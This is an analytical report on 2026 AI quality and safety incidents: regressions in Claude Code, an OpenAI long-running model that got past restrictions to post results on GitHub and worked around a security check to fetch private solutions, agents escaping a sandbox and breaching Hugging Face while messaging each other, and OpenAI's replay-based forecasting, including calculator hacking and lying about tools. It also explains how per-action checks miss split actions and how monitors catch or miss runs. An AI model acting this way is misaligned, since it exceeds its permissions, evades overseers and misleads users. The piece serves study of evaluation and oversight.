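Anthropic then tested medium effort. In its evals, medium effort had "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks. It also avoided the occasional very long waits and made users' allowances last longer. Anthropic made it the default on 4 March and explained the change in a message inside the product.

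The evals detected the loss before release, but they couldn't measure how much users would mind it. Suppose medium effort saves two minutes per task but raises the share of failed tasks from 10% to 13%. With the same eval scores, medium effort could be better or worse for users, depending on how much time they lose to each failure. If a user loses half an hour per failure, the extra failures add 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 minutes per task, and medium effort is better. If each failure means three hours of looking for a bug, they add 0.03 × 180 = 5.4 minutes per task, and medium effort is worse.

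The feedback behind the change was also one-sided. While the default was high, users noticed the wait, but they had no reason to mention mistakes that Claude wasn't making.

After the change, users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector so they could choose more thinking, but most stayed on medium effort. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team admitted on Hacker News that the company should have anticipated this. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

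### What Claude lost after a break

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that Claude can later see why it made an edit. It also relies on a cache, a temporary store of text the model has already processed. Cherny explained that all messages except the newest usually come from the cache. After an hour without activity, the cache expires and the model has to process the whole conversation again. In an extreme case, that means processing more than 900,000 tokens at once, which uses up a significant part of some users' allowance.

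The team tried dropping old tool results, old messages or old reasoning from idle sessions, and dropping the reasoning worked best. They planned to do this once, when the user came back, and then go back to sending the reasoning in full. But the version released on 26 March kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session.

The harness set the API to keep the reasoning from only one turn. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the documentation for this setting, a turn begins with a user's message and continues through all the tool calls that follow. With a limit of one, the API removes the reasoning from every earlier turn whenever the user sends a new message.

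Suppose a programmer is using Claude Code to fix the refund function that returned -2 for a $3 item. She takes a 70-minute lunch break and then makes four requests.

| Request after lunch | Reasoning since lunch that Claude should have had | What it had when the request arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the function | None yet | None |
| Write tests for it | Why the smallest refund is now zero | None |
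| Do the same for exchanges | The above, and why the tests include a $5 item | None |
| Use cents (sent while Claude is still editing the exchange code) | The above, and its plan for exchanges | None |

Claude still had her messages, its own edits and the results of its tool calls. It could see that it had set the smallest refund to zero, but it could no longer see why. It might therefore read the same files again or choose a different rule for exchanges. The request about cents was the most harmful because it started a new turn in the middle of a task, which removed the reasoning for the work in progress.

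These losses match the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users reported. Clearing the reasoning also invalidated the cache from that point on, so a feature meant to save tokens used more of them. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowances unusually fast.

### The test that needed a second message

The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and the staff's own use of the product. Yet a fairly simple test would have caught it:

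1. Start a session and let Claude reason through a few turns.
2. Move the clock forward by 61 minutes and send a message. Check that the harness tells the API to clear the old reasoning.
3. Send another message straight away. Check that the harness does not tell the API to clear anything.

This test can be exact. A mock API can record what the harness sends, so the test needs no model and only one run. With the real API, the test can check how many turns of reasoning the API has cleared, since each response includes that number.

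A test that stopped after step 2 would have passed, because clearing the reasoning is correct at that point. A test that inspected the conversation history on the user's computer would also have passed, because the clearing happens on Anthropic's servers and the local copy stays complete.

Old regression tests had little reason to include a pause, because pauses had previously affected what a request cost and not what it contained. A session also has many other properties that a test could vary. Suppose a tester considers three lengths of pause (none, under an hour, over an hour), three positions after it (first message, second, later), whether a tool is running, three models, three levels of effort, and whether the screen shows the reasoning. That makes

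3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 324 combinations

Testers often settle for covering every pair of values, which takes at most a dozen tests here. At least one would include a second message sent after a pause of more than an hour. But the method covers only the properties that somebody thought to list.

Still, the 26 March change was about idle sessions, and the clearing was designed to happen once. Testing that would have required a second message. The omission is understandable, but this was one of the easier tests to think of.

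Willison often returns to idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. He had 11 of them open when he read Anthropic's explanation, and he estimates that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. Several people on Hacker News described the same habit. These heavy users may not be typical, but Anthropic could count how often people return to a session after an hour and choose its tests accordingly.

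### Why staff didn't see the bug

Software companies often have employees use a product before and after release, hoping they will find its faults first. But many Anthropic employees were using a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, which differed from the public one.

Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One was a server-side experiment on message queuing that Anthropic ran for staff only. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed the bug even when they tested public builds, and they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

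The display change also made the bug harder to find through systematic testing. The bug now appeared only when three conditions were combined (a long pause, a second message and the right display), so tests that covered only pairs of conditions could have missed it.

Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build. This would remove the effect of staff-only features, but not of the display change, which hid the bug in public builds too. Recording which experiments are active in each session, and comparing complaints from sessions with and without each experiment, would also help.

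### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, found no regression, and released it with the model on 16 April.

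Like code, a line in a system prompt is used in every session and can change what the agent does in any of them. But programmers can't run the line by itself or trace which tasks it will affect. To find out how a word limit affects database work, they have to run the whole agent on database work.

The limit affects more than commentary for the user, because the text between tool calls also becomes part of the context for the next step. Claude can use it to note what it has found and what it still has to check. A user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* argued that demands for brevity make Claude skip the narration that would expose a mismatch with its source. This explanation is plausible and fits Anthropic's remark about hard problems, but neither the user nor Anthropic tested it directly.

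The instruction was a response to the wordiness of Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

### Removing one line at a time

Anthropic found the damage by ablation, in which the team runs its evals with the full system prompt, deletes one line and runs them again. If the score rises, the line was probably harmful. The team used a broader set of evals than it had before release, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

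Each deleted line needs its own run of the evals, and lines can interact. Anthropic says the word limit hurt coding in combination with other prompt changes. Deleting a single line can reveal this kind of harm if the other lines stay in place. It can miss the harm when two lines each cause it alone, because the remaining line still keeps the score down. Testing every pair of lines in a 20-line prompt would take another 190 runs.

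### Too small to see, or on other tasks

The earlier evals may have missed the drop because it was small. Detecting a fall of three percentage points can take more than a thousand trials per version. Anthropic doesn't say how many trials it ran, or whether its 3% means percentage points.

Another possibility is that the earlier evals left out the tasks that got worse. The drop appeared only after Anthropic widened the set of evals, and then on only one of them. If performance had worsened equally on all programming tasks, several scores should have dropped slightly.

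A single bad result among many could also be chance. If the broader set had 20 evals, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But the same eval dropped for two models. If their errors were independent, the chance of both models having a false alarm on the same eval, for any of the 20, would be only about 5%. The drop was therefore probably real and limited to certain kinds of task.

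The size of the measured drop also depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose the word limit lowers scores by 15 points on long, difficult tasks and has no effect on the rest. If a fifth of the tasks in a suite are long and difficult, the average falls by 3 points. If only a twentieth are, it falls by 0.75 points, and detecting the drop takes roughly 16 times as many trials. In a suite without such tasks, the average doesn't fall at all.

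The choice of tasks seems the more likely cause, given this evidence. Anthropic already believed that Opus 4.7 did better on hard problems when it wrote more, so hard problems were the obvious tasks for testing whether making it write less would hurt its performance.

### New checks and what they cost

Anthropic now promises to run a broad suite of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and has told its developers to restrict instructions meant for one model to that model. For any change that might make Claude less capable, it also promises a gradual rollout and a soak period, which gives problems time to appear in use.

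Running broad evals on every release is expensive because companies update their agents so often. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April to 2.1.116 on 20 April. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that five open-source harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. At 18 releases a week, running 1,000 trials per release would mean 18,000 trials a week.

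They also tested 35 successive releases of one of these harnesses, Qwen Code, on 50 programming tasks, using the same model throughout. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, but later versions used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Every change that they identified as the cause of a drop in quality had passed all the project's automated checks. The riskiest changes were to the layer that communicates with the model and to context management, the part of the harness that decides what the model sees. The bug in Claude Code was also in context management.

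The study used only 50 tasks, so it could easily have missed small changes in the success rate, and the links it found between components and quality are correlations. Its advice to track tokens and tool calls as well as success is still useful here, because the idle-session bug caused repeated cache misses, which a harness can count exactly.

Anthropic also tried its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found it and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is now giving its reviewer access to more repositories.

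This is encouraging but weak evidence. It covers one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't say how many times it ran each model or how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raises on sound code. Even a perfect code reviewer would have found no bug in the effort change, because it worked as intended.

### What users disputed

Anthropic says in its explanation that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is true of the models themselves, which stayed the same. But many users were unconvinced, because two of the three changes were deliberate decisions to have Claude think or write less. Anthropic knew from its evals that medium effort made Claude Code slightly less capable, and users experience the product as a whole.

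Some people on Hacker News suspected that Anthropic had cleared the reasoning to save itself money. Cherny said the aim was to spare users the cost of resuming a long session. Both could be true, since processing fewer tokens is cheaper for Anthropic and its users. Several users would have preferred to see the price of resuming with the full history and then decide. Claude Code now shows users how many tokens they would save by clearing the conversation.

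The delay caused more anger. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and that some users felt "gaslit". *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (LeadDev, 2026) quotes Rajesh Jethwa, a consultancy's technology chief, who wanted notices during the incident, even before anyone knew the cause.

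The three changes also may not explain everything. According to InfoQ, one user found that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed the limit. Others complained that Claude Code hands work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expect, which Anthropic didn't mention in its explanation. Nolan reports that the security executive Dave Kennedy put the fall in code quality at 47%, far more than the 3% that Anthropic found on one eval. Kennedy's figure combines defects, security problems and completed tasks, so the two are hard to compare.

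The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude, which used to read code before changing it, had begun to edit first. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she dates the decline to around February, before any of the three changes.

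One of her measures fits Anthropic's dates better. Her team's scripts flagged when Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for permission it didn't need. They flagged no cases in early March and about ten a day afterwards.

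## How a long-running OpenAI model failed in ways its tests did not cover

The changes to Claude Code affected an agent whose model stayed the same, but in 2026 OpenAI had trouble with a new model, designed to work alone for very long periods. It first made news in May, when OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI also allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company.

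OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that a long-running model, once deployed, did things that the pre-deployment evals had not captured. The company paused access, built new evals and safeguards, and then restored limited internal use several weeks before the paper was published.

### Two unwanted actions

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed the contest's instructions, got past restrictions that should have blocked outside access, and published its result.

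OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

In the other incident, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model worked around the check and told the user it was doing so.

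Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction. The new one spent an hour looking for a way to publish its result, so a ten-minute test would have shown it staying within its limits. OpenAI doesn't say how many such incidents occurred, or in how many runs, so outsiders can't estimate how common they were.

### Why short tests don't add up to a long one

A long run gives a model more chances to do something seriously wrong. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 at every step and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one such action in n steps is

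1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

which is 0.2% for 20 steps and 39% for 5,000.

A team can't reliably calculate the risk of a long run from the rate of wrong actions per step in short trials, because the risk changes during a run and some failures take many steps to develop. If the assumptions above held, long tests would be unnecessary, since 250 trials of 20 steps also total 5,000 steps and would have the same 39% chance of revealing a wrong action.

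Failures can also cluster in a few runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model went badly off course in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to how full the model's context window was.

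The 39% may be too high because wrong actions can cluster, just as sticky routing concentrated Claude's bad answers on fewer users. If wrong actions occur at the same average rate but in bursts of ten, only about 5% of the 5,000-step runs contain any, so a team that tries only a few long runs will probably miss them.

### Trying again after a setback

The calculation also treats every step alike, whereas a persistent model may make many attempts to pass the same obstacle. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success. A model that gives up after one attempt gets through 2% of the time, but a model that makes 50 gets through

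1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

of the time. It may do even better if it learns something from each refusal.

A separate incident provides some evidence for this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In its technical report, OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

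Difficult tasks made this worse. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. A test suite with only solvable tasks would miss this kind of failure, so some tasks should be impossible to finish within the rules, and the agent should pass them by stopping and saying so.

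### Forgetting an early instruction

A long run eventually exceeds what the model can take in at once, so the harness has to shorten the history. *The Horizon Gap* points out that a method designed to keep information useful for the task may drop a safety rule that hasn't come up since the start.

Suppose the shop gives its refund agent a backlog of 2,000 complaints, and the manager tells it not to contact customers in a legal dispute with the shop. The first such customer appears in complaint 1,600. By then, the harness has summarised the history many times. The refund rules are still in the summary because the agent uses them constantly, but the manager's instruction may be gone. A test with ten complaints would end before the first summary.

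If forgetting raises the chance of a serious error from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 after step 2,000, the risk over 5,000 steps becomes

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ × 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

Short trials would still show a rate of 1 in 10,000. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training the model to remember them made it follow them for longer.

### A bad result from acceptable steps

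An agent can fail even when no single step is clearly wrong. Suppose the refund tool rejects any payment over $100 because larger refunds need a manager's approval. A customer is owed $250, and the agent pays her $100, $100 and $50. Each payment passes when checked separately, but together they bypass the manager's approval.

Many controls on AI assistants work like that check. They block a forbidden action or ask the user to approve a sensitive one, but they don't track what a series of actions is leading to. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole run as it unfolds and can pause the session and alert the user. In the incident with the private solutions, the model stated what it was doing, so a monitor that read the transcript could easily have caught it. Catching a model that didn't reveal its plans would be much harder.

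### Emergent, or only untested at that length

An emergent failure appears when the whole system is in use but not when a team tests each part alone. The parts include the model, the harness, the tools, the instructions and any other agents. The split refund is an example. The tool correctly rejects payments over $100 and the model correctly works out that the customer is owed $250, but together they pay out the money without the required approval. A failure can be emergent even if somebody predicted it.

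The GitHub incident was arguably emergent, because it took two conflicting instructions, a weakness in the sandbox and a model that kept trying for an hour. Without any one of these, the result would probably have stayed inside OpenAI. Research on other agents also suggests that long runs fail differently from short ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs by several families of models and found that as tasks got longer, models succeeded less often and the mix of failures changed. Early planning mistakes carried over into later actions, and models lost track of constraints as their context filled up.

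The other reading is that OpenAI hadn't tested for these failures in runs of that length. Its account supports this, because the model published its result during an evaluation that ran long enough to produce the failure but was meant to measure how well the model could do the task. Each part also had a fault that someone could have found separately.

| Part | Fault | A test that might have found it |
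|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The contest's rules contradicted OpenAI's | Compare the two before the run |
| Sandbox | It had a weakness | Have a security tester spend a day on it |
| Model | It kept looking for a way past a restriction | Give it hours on a task it can't finish within the rules |

By the strict definition, the GitHub incident was not emergent. The incident with the private solutions is less clear, since the security check may have worked as designed on every action it examined. These failures seem mostly to involve behavior that had not been tested in runs that long. Longer evals of the complete agent could have caught them, but only if they graded whether the agent followed instructions as well as the results it produced.

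Interaction between agents is a clearer example of emergence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the Hugging Face incident for the evaluation organisation METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Testing each agent separately could not have revealed what they could do together.

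Contact between agents also makes test results harder to interpret. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI warned in September that communication between runs can undermine the assumption that evaluation samples are independent. The rule of three depends on that assumption, so if a thousand agents share what they learn, a thousand clean trials may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

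### Turning incidents into evals

During the pause, OpenAI used the failures it had observed to write adversarial evals, which put a model in situations likely to make it misbehave. An eval based on the GitHub incident might give the model a long task, contradictory instructions about where to post the result, and a restriction that blocks one of the two places. The team would run it many times with different details, so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising a familiar case.

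An eval built from an incident can show whether the model has improved because it runs the model again, whereas Chronicle's replay tests reuse the model's old output.

The grader should also count failed attempts to escape the sandbox. OpenAI says that earlier models "did not manage to find vulnerabilities" in the sandbox and gave up on posting to GitHub, but this doesn't make clear how hard they looked. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a model searching for a way out is a serious problem even if it finds none. A grader that recorded only successful escapes would have passed those models, and the team would have missed an early warning.

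OpenAI also says that an eval is most useful when its runs resemble real ones in kind and length. Matching the length of long runs takes a lot of compute. A suite with 150 trials takes 3,000 steps if each trial has 20 steps, and 750,000 if each has 5,000.

An eval built from an incident, however realistic, covers only a failure that somebody has already seen. OpenAI has another method, Deployment Simulation, which replays past conversations to predict failures before release.

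### Did the new evals make the model safer?

OpenAI says that improving the model's performance on the evals derived from incidents led to safer behaviour in production. It gives no figures and describes no experiment that separates this effect from those of its other changes. Before restoring access, it also added the monitor and let users see more of what the model was doing. Either could have reduced the number of serious incidents without changing the model's behaviour.

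The test that OpenAI does describe mainly checked the safeguards. OpenAI reran the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the actions they missed as low severity. One missed command would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

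According to a footnote, the model may not repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, both because of the usual randomness and because OpenAI could not reconstruct the original situations perfectly. For example, if a failure recurs in 30% of replays, a single replay will miss it 70% of the time, and it takes nine replays to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it once or more. OpenAI doesn't say how often it replayed each situation.

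Developers can also test a monitor on recorded activity, without running the model again. OpenAI later did this for the Hugging Face incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In that test, the expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. This kind of test works even if the failure doesn't recur, but OpenAI already knew what the monitoring had to find. A new incident that September is better evidence that the monitoring works. When a model in training reached the internet without permission, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

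OpenAI also reports that it has seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since the model returned. This is hard to interpret without the number of runs. Even 100 long runs with no serious incidents would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

Somewhat better evidence supports the general idea that evals of known failures can predict behaviour in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings. Models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable eval cases, so the eval overestimated how often they ignore warnings. But models that scored better on the eval also tended to do better in production. A team could therefore use such an eval to choose between two models, though not to estimate how often either will misbehave. The study also doesn't show that training a model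 until it passes the eval will improve its behaviour elsewhere.

Eval results also depend on the harness. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an eval that measures how often models attack infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the harness and system prompt that customers get could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. But the incident occurred in a research set-up without those protections, so an eval based on it for internal use would need the internal harness, which may differ from the public one.

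### What critics said

thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but he doesn't accept that the failures were surprising. AI safety researchers had long predicted that a capable model would pursue its task at the expense of its instructions, and he calls this "the most classic alignment failure of all". If he is right, these were untested risks and not unforeseen failures, even if nobody predicted the particular way past each restriction.

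He also doubts that forgetting was the main cause, though he notes that OpenAI offered better memory only as an example of its improvements. The two incidents support his doubts. In one, forgetting might explain why the model posted to GitHub instead of Slack, but it hardly explains why the model spent an hour getting past a restriction that was still in force. In the other, the model explicitly stated that it was working around the check.

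He mainly objects that OpenAI treated the symptoms. The safeguards catch more attempts, but he sees no sign that the model is less inclined to make them, and he expects more capable models to find routes that the monitor misses. He wanted OpenAI to report that the model now rarely attempts such things. The criticism is a little harsh, because OpenAI did train the model to behave better. But its post doesn't give the rate of attempts before and after, so readers can't tell how much the model itself improved.

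Other critics question whether internal use is a safe way to discover failures. Like a staged rollout, it limits the number of users, but one long run that can reach the internet can affect people who never used the model, as happened to the speedrun's participants. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, who compares the Hugging Face incident to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground.

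OpenAI has since made internal use a separate stage in its safety process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, calls for containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and further protections before outside release. In *How we measure alignment*, the company said it was still working to expand its evals in areas including longer interactions.

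ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in the alignment evals that OpenAI runs after training. People who didn't write those evals may be better able to notice what the evals miss, provided they can also see how staff use the models.

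## Predicting new failures by replaying past conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI announced Deployment Simulation, a method it hopes will find previously unseen failures before a model is released. The company gives a new model real conversations that people had with an older one, then searches the new answers for misbehaviour. Users have already supplied the situations, so nobody has to invent one that provokes the failure. But a person or a program still has to recognise the failure when it appears.

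Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The conversations came from four OpenAI models that reason before they answer: GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking. This is probably the strongest published test of whether a company can find new failures before its users do, although everyone who ran it works for OpenAI.

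### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose the shop wants to put a new model into its refund agent. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of customers' messages from recent conversations. Keep everything that came before each message and discard everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the team's list.
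4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for every item, and count how often each occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations with the same instructions and compare the rates.

Unlike a Chronicle replay, this method generates the model's output afresh.

Because the sample is random, both common and odd requests appear about as often as they do in real life. If the toaster mix-up happens once in 5,000 conversations, a replay of 50,000 should contain about ten cases, even though nobody has thought of it. Coverage depends on how many conversations the team can replay and how well it searches them for failures.

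OpenAI's sample included only people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, business customers, programmers using the API, and any conversation with an attached file. Software removed identifying details, and GPT-5 Thinking then graded the last answer in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

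### Which way the rates moved

A team deciding on a release mainly wants to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions with those from OpenAI's usual evals, which use "Challenging Prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. These evals cover nine of the categories, which gives 27 predictions over three model changes. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13, and the Challenging Prompts evals did so in 7.

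If the cases were independent, coin flips would get 12 or more right only about 0.2% of the time. The hard prompts did about as well as guessing, though their score is a little unfair. Three of their six misses were on extremism, where every model passed every test, so the eval predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without those three, the hard prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases. Still, the eval gave no warning when the real rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.1, because every model's score stayed at 100%.

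Of the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted 8 correctly and the hard prompts 9, so neither was much use. Nine of the 13 larger changes come from earlier releases, which the researchers studied retrospectively. The other four come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted all of them correctly.

### Forecasting the rates themselves

The simulation also predicts how often each failure will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the public announcement, puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so that a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might come out as 15 or 6.7. Some errors were far larger. These are six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers:

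| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts would have been very useful before release, and the last three would have been reassuring and wrong.

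Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, publishing their predictions and statistical tests before looking at the results. They compared the simulation with two other methods. One assumed that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. The other estimated rates from the hard prompts, using the relationship between scores and real rates for earlier models.

OpenAI's team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the real rates. The main forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcome, but not entirely before release. The team later found two mistakes in its inputs, both of which had favoured the simulation.

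| Forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes known | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Here p is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good. On the corrected figures, the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. It did beat the hard prompts, but Williams and colleagues don't treat that result as confirmed because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts that existed before release did not convincingly beat either the no-change assumption or the hard prompts.

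The preregistered score partly explains this. For a forecast rate p and a real rate q, it is

L = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

where a lower score is better. Common misbehaviour counts most, because q multiplies the first term. Across the 20 categories, the simulation lost to the unchanged rates by a total of 0.00065. It lost 0.00100 on fabricated facts and 0.00057 on calculator hacking, and gained 0.00097 on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts, it would have come out ahead. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its grader for that category is not very precise, so the main test depended heavily on one of the less reliable measurements.

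A forecast of no change is also hard to beat when the real rate barely moves. The simulation had the smaller error in only three of the nine categories where the rate moved by less than a factor of 1.5, but in eight of the other 11. A team would most want to know about those 11 categories, but nobody can tell before release which ones they will be.

### Where the errors came from

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' past messages again. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any difference had to come from the simulation. They then measured the effect of using older conversations by comparing this run with one in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from GPT-5.2's users.

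Most of the large errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating answers differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since changed it. This is fairly encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than predict what people will ask next.

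Rates also drift while a model is in use. In a typical category, they varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though system prompt updates may have caused some of the weekly variation. Using only the most recent conversations would probably help.

By July, OpenAI had found a way to cancel out some of the bias. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it simulated both the new model and the old one and compared the results. If the software misses half the cases for both models, the ratio between their rates is still right. The system card also reports that OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. The fifth step makes these forecasts better than ordinary eval scores, but it works only if a team keeps a copy of the pipeline that made the forecast.

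### Calculator hacking

Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. If a user asked for 17% of $2,340, for example, it might calculate $397.80 in the browser and present the figure as something it had looked up. The answer may well be right, but the user would wrongly believe it came from a source. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high ratings in training without doing what its developers wanted.

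The paper traces calculator hacking to GPT-5.1 but doesn't describe how OpenAI first noticed it. The researchers later found the behaviour by running their automated search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, and they conclude that the search would have found it before launch. In one place, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", but GPT-5.1's users had already encountered the behaviour when the researchers ran the search.

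The difference matters because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. An automated search can return dozens of suspicious patterns, most of them harmless, and the important one is much easier to pick out when you know what it is. Williams and colleagues don't report how many false leads the search produced. They call the result "limited positive evidence" because it rests on one relatively common behaviour, and that assessment seems about right.

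Replay can also underestimate how often a failure occurs. The simulation for GPT-5.4 predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If calculator hacking had first appeared with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had replayed 200,000 conversations to look for new failures, the real rate would have produced about 70 examples. The simulation would have produced about three, which a search could easily overlook.

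The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, contained no calculator hacking. This is good news if the newer software reproduces browser use properly, which the earlier version evidently did not.

### Searching for misbehaviour that isn't on the list

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 answers. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 conversations would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten would be 0.5%. After release, they searched 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misalignment.

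The calculation assumes that the search detects every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. Calculator hacking is the only real case that supports this assumption. The check after release adds little support because it uses the same kind of automated search. If the search doesn't classify flattery as misbehaviour, it will miss flattery in both the simulation and production, and the forecast of "nothing new" will appear to have come true.

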